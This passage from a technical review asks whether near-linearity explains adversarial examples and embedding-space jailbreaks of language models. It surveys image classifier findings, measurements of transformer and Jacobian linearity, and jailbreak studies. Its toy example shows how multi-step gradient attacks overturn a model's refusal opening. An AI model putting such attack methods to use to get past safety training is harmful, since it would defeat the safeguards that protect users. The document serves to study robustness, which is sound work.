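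| The effect grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation | Doubling the perturbation changes the logits by much more or much less than double |
| Gradient directions far outperform random directions of the same size | Random directions do about as well |

The prediction about the starting gradient is the most demanding because it directly concerns the remainder. Beating random directions is much easier, since any smooth function with many inputs and a nonzero gradient will do so for small enough perturbations, and a strongly curved function may do so for large ones too. A model can also fail the one-step test merely because the step is too long and overshoots. The language models that Ciosek and colleagues attacked failed this test by a wide margin.

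### Early evidence from image classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues found that one step was often enough to fool a classifier. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25. This is a large change, but people could still read the digits. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a smaller change caused another maxout network to misclassify 87.15% of the images.

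They also plotted the MNIST network's logits as they moved one image further along the attack direction. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong classifications held over a wide range. This is direct evidence for proportional growth, but it comes from a single image.

Training a maxout network on digits with random noise the same size as the attack hardly helped. The network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has an average inner product of zero with any fixed direction, so it seldom resembles an attack. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacks generated against it, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

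They also tested whether adversarial examples made for the maxout network would make other models choose the same wrong digit. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. This suggests that the maxout network has a lot in common with a linear classifier trained on the same data.

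These results show that the starting gradient tells the attacker a great deal, but not that the first-order approximation is accurate.

### Counting the bends along an attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the approximation more directly. Their algorithm finds every point along a straight line through a piecewise-linear network's input space where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to the line from a test image to its one-step adversarial example and to a line from the same image in a random direction, then compared the number of pieces per unit of distance.

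If the image and its adversarial example were in the same linear region, the line between them would have one piece, but it had many. For normally trained networks on one of the two image datasets, the attack direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the difference was moderate, and for about a quarter of the lines there was no difference or the random direction had more pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption behind the linear account is false, and that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions.

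The number of pieces is a poor measure of nonlinearity, though, because a function with a thousand slight bends can be closer to linear than one with a single sharp bend. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a method that explains a classifier's decisions by averaging gradients along the line from a black image to the image in question. On three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average. Yet roughly 140 to 270 evenly spaced gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact result, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000. Either neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, or the differences largely averaged out.

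Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the linear account does not require a single shared region. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on all the pieces along the attack line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was over 250%. This is much stronger evidence against the account than the number of pieces, because the remainder depends on how the gradient changes along the line.

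The result rules out an accurate first-order approximation for these networks as a group, but the starting gradient may still be a useful guide to direction. If the gradient became 3.5 times as large without changing direction, the error would be 250%, but the attacker would have picked the right direction and got a larger effect than expected. An average of percentage errors can also be dominated by a few images whose starting gradient is tiny.

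### Robust networks are more linear

If excess linearity made networks vulnerable, one might expect robust networks to be less linear. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found the opposite. They defined a local linearity measure, γ, as the largest error that the first-order approximation of the loss ℓ makes anywhere within the permitted range:

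γ(ε, *x*) = max |ℓ(*x* + δ) − ℓ(*x*) − δ · ∇ℓ(*x*)|

The maximum is over all perturbations δ that change no coordinate by more than ε. A small γ means that the loss is close to linear. It follows from the definition that

|ℓ(*x* + δ) − ℓ(*x*)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(*x*)| + γ(ε, *x*)

An attack can therefore change the loss a lot only if the gradient term is large or the approximation is poor.

Qin and colleagues gave five copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarial training, and varied how many gradient steps the training attack took. The limit ε was 8/255. They then attacked each finished network with a much stronger method:

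| Gradient steps in the training attack | Approximate size of γ | Accuracy on normal images, % | Accuracy under strong attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7 | 45.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 46.1 |

The networks trained against one or two attack steps had learned to make the loss jagged around each image. This misleads an attacker who computes only a few gradients, but one who computes more can still find adversarial examples. This is an example of gradient masking, in which gradients become uninformative but the bad outputs remain reachable. Only the nearly linear networks in this experiment had real protection, and they had a good deal of it.

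Stronger training attacks might improve robustness for some other reason, so Qin and colleagues also trained networks to keep γ itself small. With two gradient steps per update, penalising γ gave 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 0% for ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, penalising both γ and the gradient term raised accuracy under attack from 39.7% to 47.0% and cut training time from 36 hours to 7.

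Linearity of the loss can protect a classifier because cross-entropy is never negative. Suppose the loss is exactly linear over the permitted range and some perturbation raises it by more than its starting value. The opposite perturbation would then push it below zero, which is impossible. So no perturbation can more than double the loss. If the approximation is slightly off, the limit becomes

ℓ(*x* + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(*x*) + 2γ

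For an image that the classifier labels correctly with 90% probability, the loss is 0.105. With a γ of 0.1, no permitted attack can raise it above 0.41, so the probability of the correct label stays above 66%. With a γ of 10, the limit from the same formula is 20, which is too high to offer any protection. Qin and colleagues derive a similar limit on the gradient term from a quadratic approximation of the loss.

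This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with linear logits. A classifier with perfectly linear logits and a large gradient is easy to attack, and its loss has a large γ because the loss must curve upwards from near zero as the attack succeeds. The experiment also compared only networks with adversarial training, so it doesn't show how linear an ordinary classifier is. The limit gives little protection against an attacker who wants a language model to give an answer it would normally refuse to give. That attacker starts with a high loss on the target answer and tries to lower it, so even a linear loss can fall a long way.

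Measurements by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) support parts of both views. A decision boundary is the surface where a classifier changes its answer. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued for 50 directions. In a normally trained network, even the change needed in the 50th direction was hard to see. The boundary was usually also close in the directions between these. This result supports Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that adversarial examples fill broad regions and contradicts the older idea that they lie in isolated pockets.

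But the boundary was more curved in the attack directions than in random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter. Sotoudeh and Thakur had found the same pattern by counting linear pieces, and networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer of them. Ordinary classifiers thus seem least linear in the directions where they are easiest to attack.

### The best case for the linear account

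The strongest support for Goodfellow and colleagues is a mathematical proof. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of one output. They scaled the input *x* to have length √*d*, where *d* is the number of input coordinates. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are then both roughly constant, whatever *d* is, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √*d*. A single step of roughly constant length therefore flips the sign. That step is about 1/√*d* as long as the input, or around 1/64 for 4,096 coordinates, ignoring the constants in the proof.

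Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. The outline of their proof shows how accuracy and gradient size work together. With high probability:

1. The output is at most *a* in size.
2. The gradient at the starting input has length at least *C*.
3. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

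The gradient therefore has length at least 2*C*/3 everywhere within that distance. Following it for a distance of 2*a*/*C* changes the output by at least 4*a*/3, which is more than *a*, so the sign flips. This outline assumes the attacker follows the gradient continuously, but the full proof shows that a single step also works. The third condition holds in high dimension because the change in the gradient shrinks as the input dimension grows.

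Daniely and Mehalel's proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Bubeck and colleagues cover both smooth activations and the ReLU, but only in two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove the result for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The function such a network computes bends wherever a unit switches on or off, but in a wide network each unit contributes so little that the gradient barely changes overall. This answers the objection that an attack crosses many linear pieces.

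Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random network becomes almost constant if its depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs. A constant function is linear, but it has no gradient to exploit and no adversarial examples.

The main limitation of these theorems is that they apply to networks with random weights, which nobody uses in practice. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that some lose much of their near-linearity. Still, the theorems show that near-linearity is enough for a one-step attack when the gradient is large enough, and that many networks are in this condition before training.

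### Rival accounts

Other explanations mostly concern why the gradient is large and where it points. They can be true whether or not the gradient stays constant along an attack, so evidence for them isn't necessarily evidence against local linearity.

According to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, classifiers rely on features that are predictive but fragile. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lai, Dong and Jin, 2023), which reviews this debate, gives the example of faint textures that help a classifier identify an object but mean nothing to a person. Training makes a network respond to such features, and an attacker can change them with a small perturbation. On this view, an adversarial example exploits something the network correctly learned about its data. Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples may be bugs caused by limited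 data, overfitting or labelling errors. Later work found that fragile features help much less when networks learn without labels or transfer what they learned to a new task, so these features may be shortcuts specific to one way of training.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) lists large Jacobians and the geometry of decision boundaries among the other proposed causes, and cites evidence that networks are linear only locally.

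Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin criticised the linear account more directly. Some linear image classifiers have no adversarial examples, they pointed out, so linearity alone can't explain the vulnerability. They proposed that it comes from tilted decision boundaries. Suppose that the examples of one class lie at (1, 0) and those of the other at (−1, 0). A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate and separates them perfectly, and an attacker must move an example a distance of 1 to reach its boundary. A linear classifier with weights (1, 10) has the same test accuracy, because the second coordinate is always zero in this data. But its boundary is tilted so far that it passes within a distance of 0.1 of every example, and an attacker can reach it by moving mainly along the second coordinate.

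## How close to linear are language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and from networks with random weights. Language models contain several nonlinear operations. Their layers divide each vector by a measure of its size (normalisation), pass numbers through curved activation functions, and use softmax to turn attention scores into weights. Several papers have nevertheless described language models as linear, though not all in the same sense.

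An attacker who relies on local linearity needs to predict the model's output at a new input using only its output and Jacobian at the current one. A matrix that reproduces the output at the current input is much easier to find, but it may not help predict the output at the new one.

### Reproducing an output and predicting a change

A matrix of this kind is the subject of a 2025 workshop paper by Golden, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear operation in many open-weight models amounts to multiplying the input by something that itself depends on the input. Normalisation divides a vector by a number computed from that vector. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, which are linear in the input, using weights that are not. Golden runs the model on a request, then freezes the divisors, the attention weights and the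 nonlinear factors in the activation functions at the values they took. What remains is linear all the way from the input embeddings to the vector after the last layer. Its matrix of derivatives is the detached Jacobian, with one block *Jᵢ*⁺ for each input token, and the output *y* is

*y* = *J*₁⁺*x*₁ + *J*₂⁺*x*₂ + … + *Jₖ*⁺*xₖ*

In Llama 3.2 3B, each block is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. In double-precision arithmetic, the sum reproduces the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden demonstrates this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

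A function of one number is enough to show what the detached Jacobian leaves out. Qwen 3 uses an activation function called Swish, which in its simplest form is *f*(*x*) = *x* · sigmoid(*x*). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. At *x* = 2 it equals 0.881, so *f*(2) = 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881 gives a linear function that reproduces this value exactly. The tangent, which is the ordinary first-order approximation, has a slope of 1.091 at the same point. Moving to *x* = 3 separates the two:

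| Method | Value at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|
| Frozen factor from *x* = 2 | 2.642 |
| Tangent from *x* = 2 | 2.852 |
| True value | 2.858 |

The frozen factor differs from the true slope because the sigmoid also rises with *x*. For some inputs the two even have opposite signs. At *x* = −2 the frozen factor is 0.119, which implies that raising *x* slightly will raise *f*, but the true slope is −0.091, so *f* falls.

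The tangent can't replace the frozen factor either. Multiplying the slope at *x* = 2 by the input gives 2.18, not the true output of 1.762. Golden found the same in full-sized models, where multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input embeddings gave vectors far from the true output. This test in effect extrapolates from the input all the way to zero, so its failure isn't evidence against local linearity. Normalisation alone would make it fail. Rescaling a vector before normalising it doesn't change the result, so the slope in that direction is zero, and so is the Jacobian multiplied by the vector.

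An error of 10⁻¹³ isn't evidence for local linearity either, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output. The small error confirms that the frozen factors account for the whole computation, which makes the matrices useful for studying how a model arrived at a prediction. Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear and warns that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away, because the function is highly curved. The paper treats this as a minor limitation because text reaches only isolated points in the embedding space, but an embedding-space attacker works mostly between those points.

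That warning, too, is about the detached Jacobian, which can change faster than the ordinary one. In the Swish example, the frozen factor rises by 8% between *x* = 2 and *x* = 3, while the slope changes by only 0.2%. Researchers have to measure the ordinary Jacobian or the remainder to find out how far a gradient can be trusted.

### One matrix for every input

An earlier claim of linearity concerned single layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the vectors that enter a layer for many tokens and the vectors that leave it. They then looked for one matrix that would turn every input vector into its output. If *X* and *Y* hold the two sets of vectors, centred and scaled to the same overall size, the linearity score is

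1 − min ‖*XA* − *Y*‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices *A*. A score of 1 means that a single matrix predicts every output perfectly. The scores were close to 1 for all the transformer decoders they tested, which included GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models, and reached about 0.99.

Most of this measured linearity comes from how transformer layers are connected. Each layer adds a vector to its input, and the running total is called the residual stream. Suppose the added vector is a tenth as long as the stream and completely unpredictable from it. The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, then predicts everything in the layer's output except the added vector, which makes up about 1% of the output's squared length. The linearity score is 0.99, even though nothing the layer computed was linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers add little compared with the size of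 the stream. When they subtracted the stream and scored only the added vectors, the linearity score was clearly lower.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, made a similar measurement on the feed-forward step alone, without the residual stream. For each of the 12 layers in three small models, he computed the best linear fit between the step's inputs and outputs, then measured the share of the variance it explained on held-out text:

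| Variance explained by a linear fit | Lowest layer | Median layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.996 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| llama-160m | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Near-linear and strongly nonlinear layers can be adjacent. In llama-160m, the linearity score drops from 0.98 in the fourth layer to 0.39 in the fifth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of layers and activation function, but their linearity varies very differently across layers, so Whipp concludes that training determines how linear a layer is. Replacing the second feed-forward step with its best linear fit raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1, but Pythia's by 63.

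A linear fit can even look poor because of the method used to find it. When Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent on GPT-2's second feed-forward step, it explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Gradient descent was slow because a few coordinates had far larger variance than the rest. Those coordinates can also inflate the 95% figure, because a fit that captures only them already explains most of the variance.

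These scores measure how well one matrix works for all ordinary inputs at once, not how accurate the gradient at one input is nearby. The best straight line through *x*² between −1 and 1 is flat and explains none of the variance, yet the tangent at 0.5 predicts the value at 0.51 to within 0.0001. Conversely, a straight line explains more than 99.9% of the variance of *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) over the same range, but the function's slope swings between −9 and 11, so its gradient at a single point is nearly useless. An attack that relies on one gradient may therefore succeed even if a layer's score is low, or fail even if it is high.

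Fine-tuning seems to increase this kind of linearity. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks, and the score with the residual stream subtracted rose in all 28 combinations. For Llama 2 7B, it rose by between 0.05 and 0.19. None of the four tasks was safety tuning, although one used preference data about helpful answers. Pretraining gradually lowered the average score, but that score included the residual stream.

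### How a layer's Jacobian varies between prompts

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared ordinary Jacobians, which comes closer to what the linear account requires. They were developing a method of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations while it runs. Computing a large model's Jacobians for every new input is slow, so they wanted to know whether they could compute them once and reuse them.

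To compare two Jacobians, they used the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate channels. Each channel responds to one input direction, writes to one output direction and has a strength, called its singular value. They kept the *m* strongest channels of each Jacobian. If the columns of *U* are a Jacobian's output directions and Σ holds their strengths, the similarity of Jacobians 1 and 2 is

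‖(*U*₁Σ₁)ᵀ(*U*₂Σ₂)‖∗ / (‖Σ₁‖ · ‖Σ₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the product's singular values, so it is large when the strong output directions of the two Jacobians overlap. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google. For unrelated prompts, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers, but still only around 0.5 in the middle. They report consistent results for other models. The activations for two different prompts can be far apart, so a similarity of 0.8 suggests that the early and late layers keep a stable structure.

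It's less clear that they keep a stable gradient, because the score uses only the output directions. Take two Jacobians with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Effect of input 1 on output 1 | Effect of input 2 on output 1 | Effect of either input on output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jacobian 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two Jacobians that respond to entirely different inputs but write to the same output have a similarity of 1. Reversing the sign of a Jacobian, or making it ten times as large, doesn't change the score either. An attacker needs to know which changes to the input will have the desired effect, which the score doesn't measure. It also ignores all but the strongest channels. Similar output directions may be enough for a steering method that adds vectors to the activations at every layer.

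Part of the similarity may also come from the residual stream, which adds the same identity matrix to every layer's Jacobian. The random matrices that Skifstad and colleagues used as a baseline have no shared component like this. The study's Jacobians describe only how the activation at the last token position affects the same position one layer later, but an attacker who appends 20 vectors to a request also affects other positions through attention.

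### How errors build up across layers

Even an accurate approximation of each layer can be a poor approximation of the whole model. Let *δₖ* be the change in the activation that enters layer *k*, and *Aₖ* the layer's Jacobian. The change that leaves the layer is

*δₖ*₊₁ = *Aₖδₖ* + *rₖ*

where *rₖ* is the layer's remainder. Skifstad and colleagues assume that each layer is smooth enough for the remainder to satisfy

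‖*rₖ*‖ ≤ ½ *Lₖ* ‖*δₖ*‖²

The constant *Lₖ* measures how strongly the layer curves. Halving the change then cuts the limit on the error to a quarter. Applying the first equation to one layer after another gives the change after the last layer, ℓ:

*δ*ℓ₊₁ = (*A*ℓ ⋯ *A*₂*A*₁)*δ*₁ + *r*ℓ + *A*ℓ*r*ℓ₋₁ + … + (*A*ℓ ⋯ *A*₂)*r*₁

The first term on the right is the first-order prediction for the whole model. Every other term is an error that arises in one layer and passes through all the later ones, which may amplify it. The errors also compound, because a change that is already larger than predicted produces a larger remainder in the next layer.

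A model made of nearly linear layers can be close to linear or far from it, depending on whether the layers amplify changes. For example, a model could have one coordinate and 26 identical layers that each turn a change *δ* into 1.1*δ* + 0.05*δ*². A change of 0.1 leaves the first layer as 0.1105, which is within half a percent of the first-order prediction of 0.11. After 26 layers, the prediction is 1.19 and the true change is 2.28. If each layer instead shrinks the change, turning *δ* into 0.9*δ* + 0.05*δ*², the final change is only about 5.5% larger than predicted. Razzhigaev and colleagues similarly note that seemingly linear blocks can combine into nonlinear outcomes.

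Skifstad and colleagues derived a limit on the accumulated error, and the actual error stayed below it at every layer in ten runs of Gemma 2 2B. But they had set each *Lₖ* to the largest value they observed in sampled runs, so this mostly confirms that the new runs resembled the sampled ones. Their method also measures the activation at every layer and corrects it when it drifts from the target, which keeps the changes small. Someone who alters only the input embeddings cannot make these corrections at later layers.

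The method's performance is indirect evidence that the Jacobians are useful. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama 3 8B, and from 3.26% to 0.12% in Qwen2.5 14B. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reduced the shares to 0.66% and 0.60%. So Jacobians computed once, around average activations, contained some useful information about how the controller's changes would carry forward, although much of the improvement didn't depend on them.

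### How quickly the approximation fails

None of these measurements shows how the error grows with the size of the change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, measured this in three models that read images as well as text: LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. They had optimised a single image perturbation *p* that makes a model give different chosen answers to different kinds of picture. Their explanation of how it works assumes that the model's image features, the vectors it computes from a picture, are close to linear around *p*. To test this, they added an image *v* to the perturbation at increasing strength α and compared the true features φ(*p* + α*v*) with the first-order approximation φ(*p*) + α*Jv*. The table gives the length of the error divided by the length of the true features:

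| Relative error | α = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.91 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| InternVL3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The models differ a great deal. InternVL3's features are almost exactly linear up to a strength of 1, where Qwen2.5-VL's error is already 49%.

Li, Li and colleagues kept raising α until the loss on the attacker's chosen answer dropped markedly, which happened at 50 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and at 200 for InternVL3. By then the errors were between 76% and 91%. The approximation had failed well before the step was large enough to make much difference to the model's answer, whereas the linear account predicts that it would still hold at that point. The predicted features still pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity to the true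 features of between 0.53 and 0.72 (1 would mean the same direction). They conclude that at such distances the approximation gives only qualitative guidance.

The small errors at low α are weaker evidence of linearity than they appear. The measure divides by the length of the whole feature vector rather than the length of the change, so predicting no change would also give a small error if the features had barely moved. Two of the models' errors also grow too slowly to fit a quadratic remainder closely, since doubling a small α would then roughly quadruple the error. InternVL3's error rises about fivefold between α = 1 and α = 2, but between 0.1 and 0.2, Qwen2.5-VL's rises only from 0.21 to 0.29 and LLaVA's from 0.05 to 0.08. Either these two models have left the quadratic regime before α reaches 0.1, or something else, such as rounding in their arithmetic, adds to the error.

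The test covers the path from pixels to image features, whereas an embedding-space attack uses the path from token embeddings to logits. The test's steps also follow the direction of a picture rather than a gradient, which matters because classifiers tend to be more curved in attack directions than in others.

### Averages over many contexts

Researchers have also measured Jacobians that span many layers, though mainly to read a model's internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens uses the Jacobian from the activation at a given layer and position to the final layer's activation at the same or a later position, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix replaces all the later layers with a single linear map,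 and the model's unembedding matrix then turns the result into a ranking of words. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top-ranked words named concepts that the model was using but had not written.

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, though, where an embedding-space attack enters, the words are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. An average over contexts can fail in this way even if the model is perfectly linear around each input. For example, if a direction triples in one context and triples with its sign reversed in another, its average effect is zero. The noisy words therefore don't show that the path from the input embeddings to the output is too nonlinear for any linear map to describe.

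Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this point in general terms. An average Jacobian, they write, "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". They computed Jacobians from the halfway point to the last layer in four open models, on prompts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to Python code, and the singular values of the average looked quite unlike those of the individual Jacobians. They also work out which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction *v* of length 1 and the averaged Jacobian *J*,

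‖*Jv*‖ = *a* · *ρ*₁ · *ρ*₂

where *a* is the average size of the effect that *v* has in single contexts. The factor *ρ*₁ measures how well the effects agree between later token positions, and *ρ*₂ how well they agree between contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a direction with a strong but inconsistent effect disappears from the average.

The lens is therefore evidence only that some directions in the middle layers have similar effects across many contexts. It doesn't show how accurate a Jacobian is for a single request, or over what distance it stays accurate.

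Some evidence about single contexts comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model family. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) used a linear model with only 32 dimensions to predict how adding a vector at each layer shifts GPT-2-large's final output, in tasks such as detecting toxicity or irony. The predicted pattern of sensitivity across layers matched the real one almost perfectly. With the linear model's size held fixed, the match improved with each larger GPT-2 model. If the trend continued, current models would be much closer to linear in this sense than GPT-2, but the largest GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for newer designs.

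### From the input embeddings to the output

An embedding-space attack acts through every layer, and its vectors may end up some distance from where they started. The existing measurements each cover only part of this:

| Source | Part of the model | Range of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Input embeddings to the vector after the last layer | One input, with no neighbours |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | One layer | Ordinary text, with one matrix for all of it |
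| Whipp | One feed-forward step | Ordinary text, with one matrix for all of it |
| Skifstad and colleagues | One layer, last position | From one prompt's activations to another's |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Pixels to image features | Steps from 0.1 to 200 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Each layer to the last | Very small changes, averaged over 1,000 prompts |
| Nettasinghe and Joseph | Each layer to the output | Added vectors within one context |

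*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) measures the ordinary derivative across nearly the whole language model, treating it as a function from the input embeddings to the last hidden state, just before the output table. For an input *x* and a direction *v* of length 1, it defines a condition number, ‖*J*(*x*)*v*‖, the rate at which that hidden state changes as the input moves along *v*. A value far above 1 means the model greatly magnifies small changes in that direction. An attacker can learn from the condition number how steep the function is at the starting point, but not how far from that point it stays that steep.

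The paper also reports that, with very small steps, its numerical estimate of the condition number settled on a value that didn't depend on the direction's singular value, and then vanished. A true derivative would depend on the singular value, because that is the amount by which the Jacobian stretches the direction. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding error probably swamped the effect of such small changes. An attacker's steps must therefore be large enough for their effect to exceed the rounding error, but small enough for the gradient to remain accurate.

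No entry in the table compares predicted and actual logits along the full path of a successful embedding-space attack. The closest is Ciosek and colleagues' comparison of one-step and ten-step attacks, which covers that path and realistic distances. However, they report only whether each attack worked, not how far the logits departed from the first-order prediction.

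## Does near-linearity explain why embedding-space jailbreaks succeed?

On the evidence so far, near-linearity explains only part of why embedding-space jailbreaks succeed. If it were the whole explanation, the first gradient would be almost enough to carry out the attack. That gradient would stay accurate until the model stopped refusing, its effect would grow in proportion to the perturbation, and random perturbations of the same size would be far less effective. Attacks on language models clearly need more than the first gradient. The evidence on the other points is more limited, and some of it fits the linear account.

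### One gradient or many

In the tests by Ciosek and colleagues, ten-step attacks succeeded almost three times as often as one-step attacks with the same size limit. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024), a paper on training image classifiers to resist attacks, treats this kind of gap as a sign that the loss is far from linear. The gap grew during training on two of the paper's classifiers.

But the loss can be nonlinear even if the logits are exactly linear. Suppose an attacker wants a model to begin with "Sure", while the model prefers to begin a refusal with "I" or "Sorry". The attacker controls two input coordinates, *x* and *y*, and may change each by at most 1. The logits are:

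- "Sure": 0
- "I": 5 − 8*x* + *y*
- "Sorry": 2 − 6*y*

| | *x* | *y* | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| One signed step of 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.03% |
| Ten signed steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 85% |

At the start, "I" has a probability of 95%, so the gradient of the loss mostly reflects how to make "I" less likely. Lowering *y* helps a little with that, but it also makes "Sorry" much more likely, so an attacker who takes one long step ends up worse off. After one short step, the new gradient points towards raising *y*, and an attacker who follows it gets the desired opening.

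The gap Ciosek and colleagues measured therefore rules out a linear loss, but the logits could still be linear. Part of the gap may come from competition between possible openings and part from curvature in the layers, but we can't tell from success rates alone how much each contributes.

### How far the vectors move

A local argument also applies only if the attack stays local. The vectors that Schwinn and colleagues append can be any size and have no original to stay close to. A first-order approximation could start from a vector's initial value, but nothing keeps the attack near that value. Near-linearity may still make each short step reliable, but it can't explain why the vectors at the end of a long path work.

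Attacks that change the request's own embeddings are a better test. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar examined successful attacks of this kind that had no size limit. Comparing the optimised embeddings with the originals, they report that the relative norms (vector lengths) and cosine similarities were both "very close to 1". They had considered limiting the distance to weaken the attacker, but dropped the idea because the attacks had moved the embeddings so little.

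They give no exact figures, and a cosine similarity close to 1 allows a larger change than it may seem to. If an embedding's length changes by a factor *r* and its cosine similarity to the original is *c*, the perturbation's length as a share of the original is

√(1 + *r*² − 2*rc*)

If an attack leaves an embedding's length unchanged, a cosine similarity of 0.999 between the original and perturbed embeddings means the perturbation is 4.5% of that length, and a similarity of 0.99 means it is 14%. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 141% of that length apart. These attacks therefore probably covered a small fraction of the distance between unrelated tokens.

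The success of small perturbations fits the linear account better than anything else about embedding-space attacks, but a small perturbation may not stay within the range where the model is nearly linear. A strongly curved function can also produce unsafe outputs close to the attack's starting point, and Easley and Farquhar's attacker took hundreds of steps to find them.

Easley and Farquhar could make the attack fail only by discarding the smallest coordinates of the gradient, with a cutoff far below the usual differences between tokens. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an attack's strength comes from many tiny changes that add up, so we would also expect this result if they are right. However, gradients shrink as the loss approaches zero, so the cutoff may have just stopped the attacks early.

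### Accuracy and proportion over longer distances

Token searches such as GCG show how well a gradient predicts the effect of a large move in embedding space. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (*ADAPT*, 2026) searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. At points along earlier GCG runs for 50 features, they sampled replacement tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which increased the activation.

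Among the replacements that helped, tokens ranked highly by the gradient were hardly more common than lower-ranked ones, but the top-ranked tokens produced a disproportionate share of the biggest gains. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, higher-ranked tokens did help more often. The gradient also consistently ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

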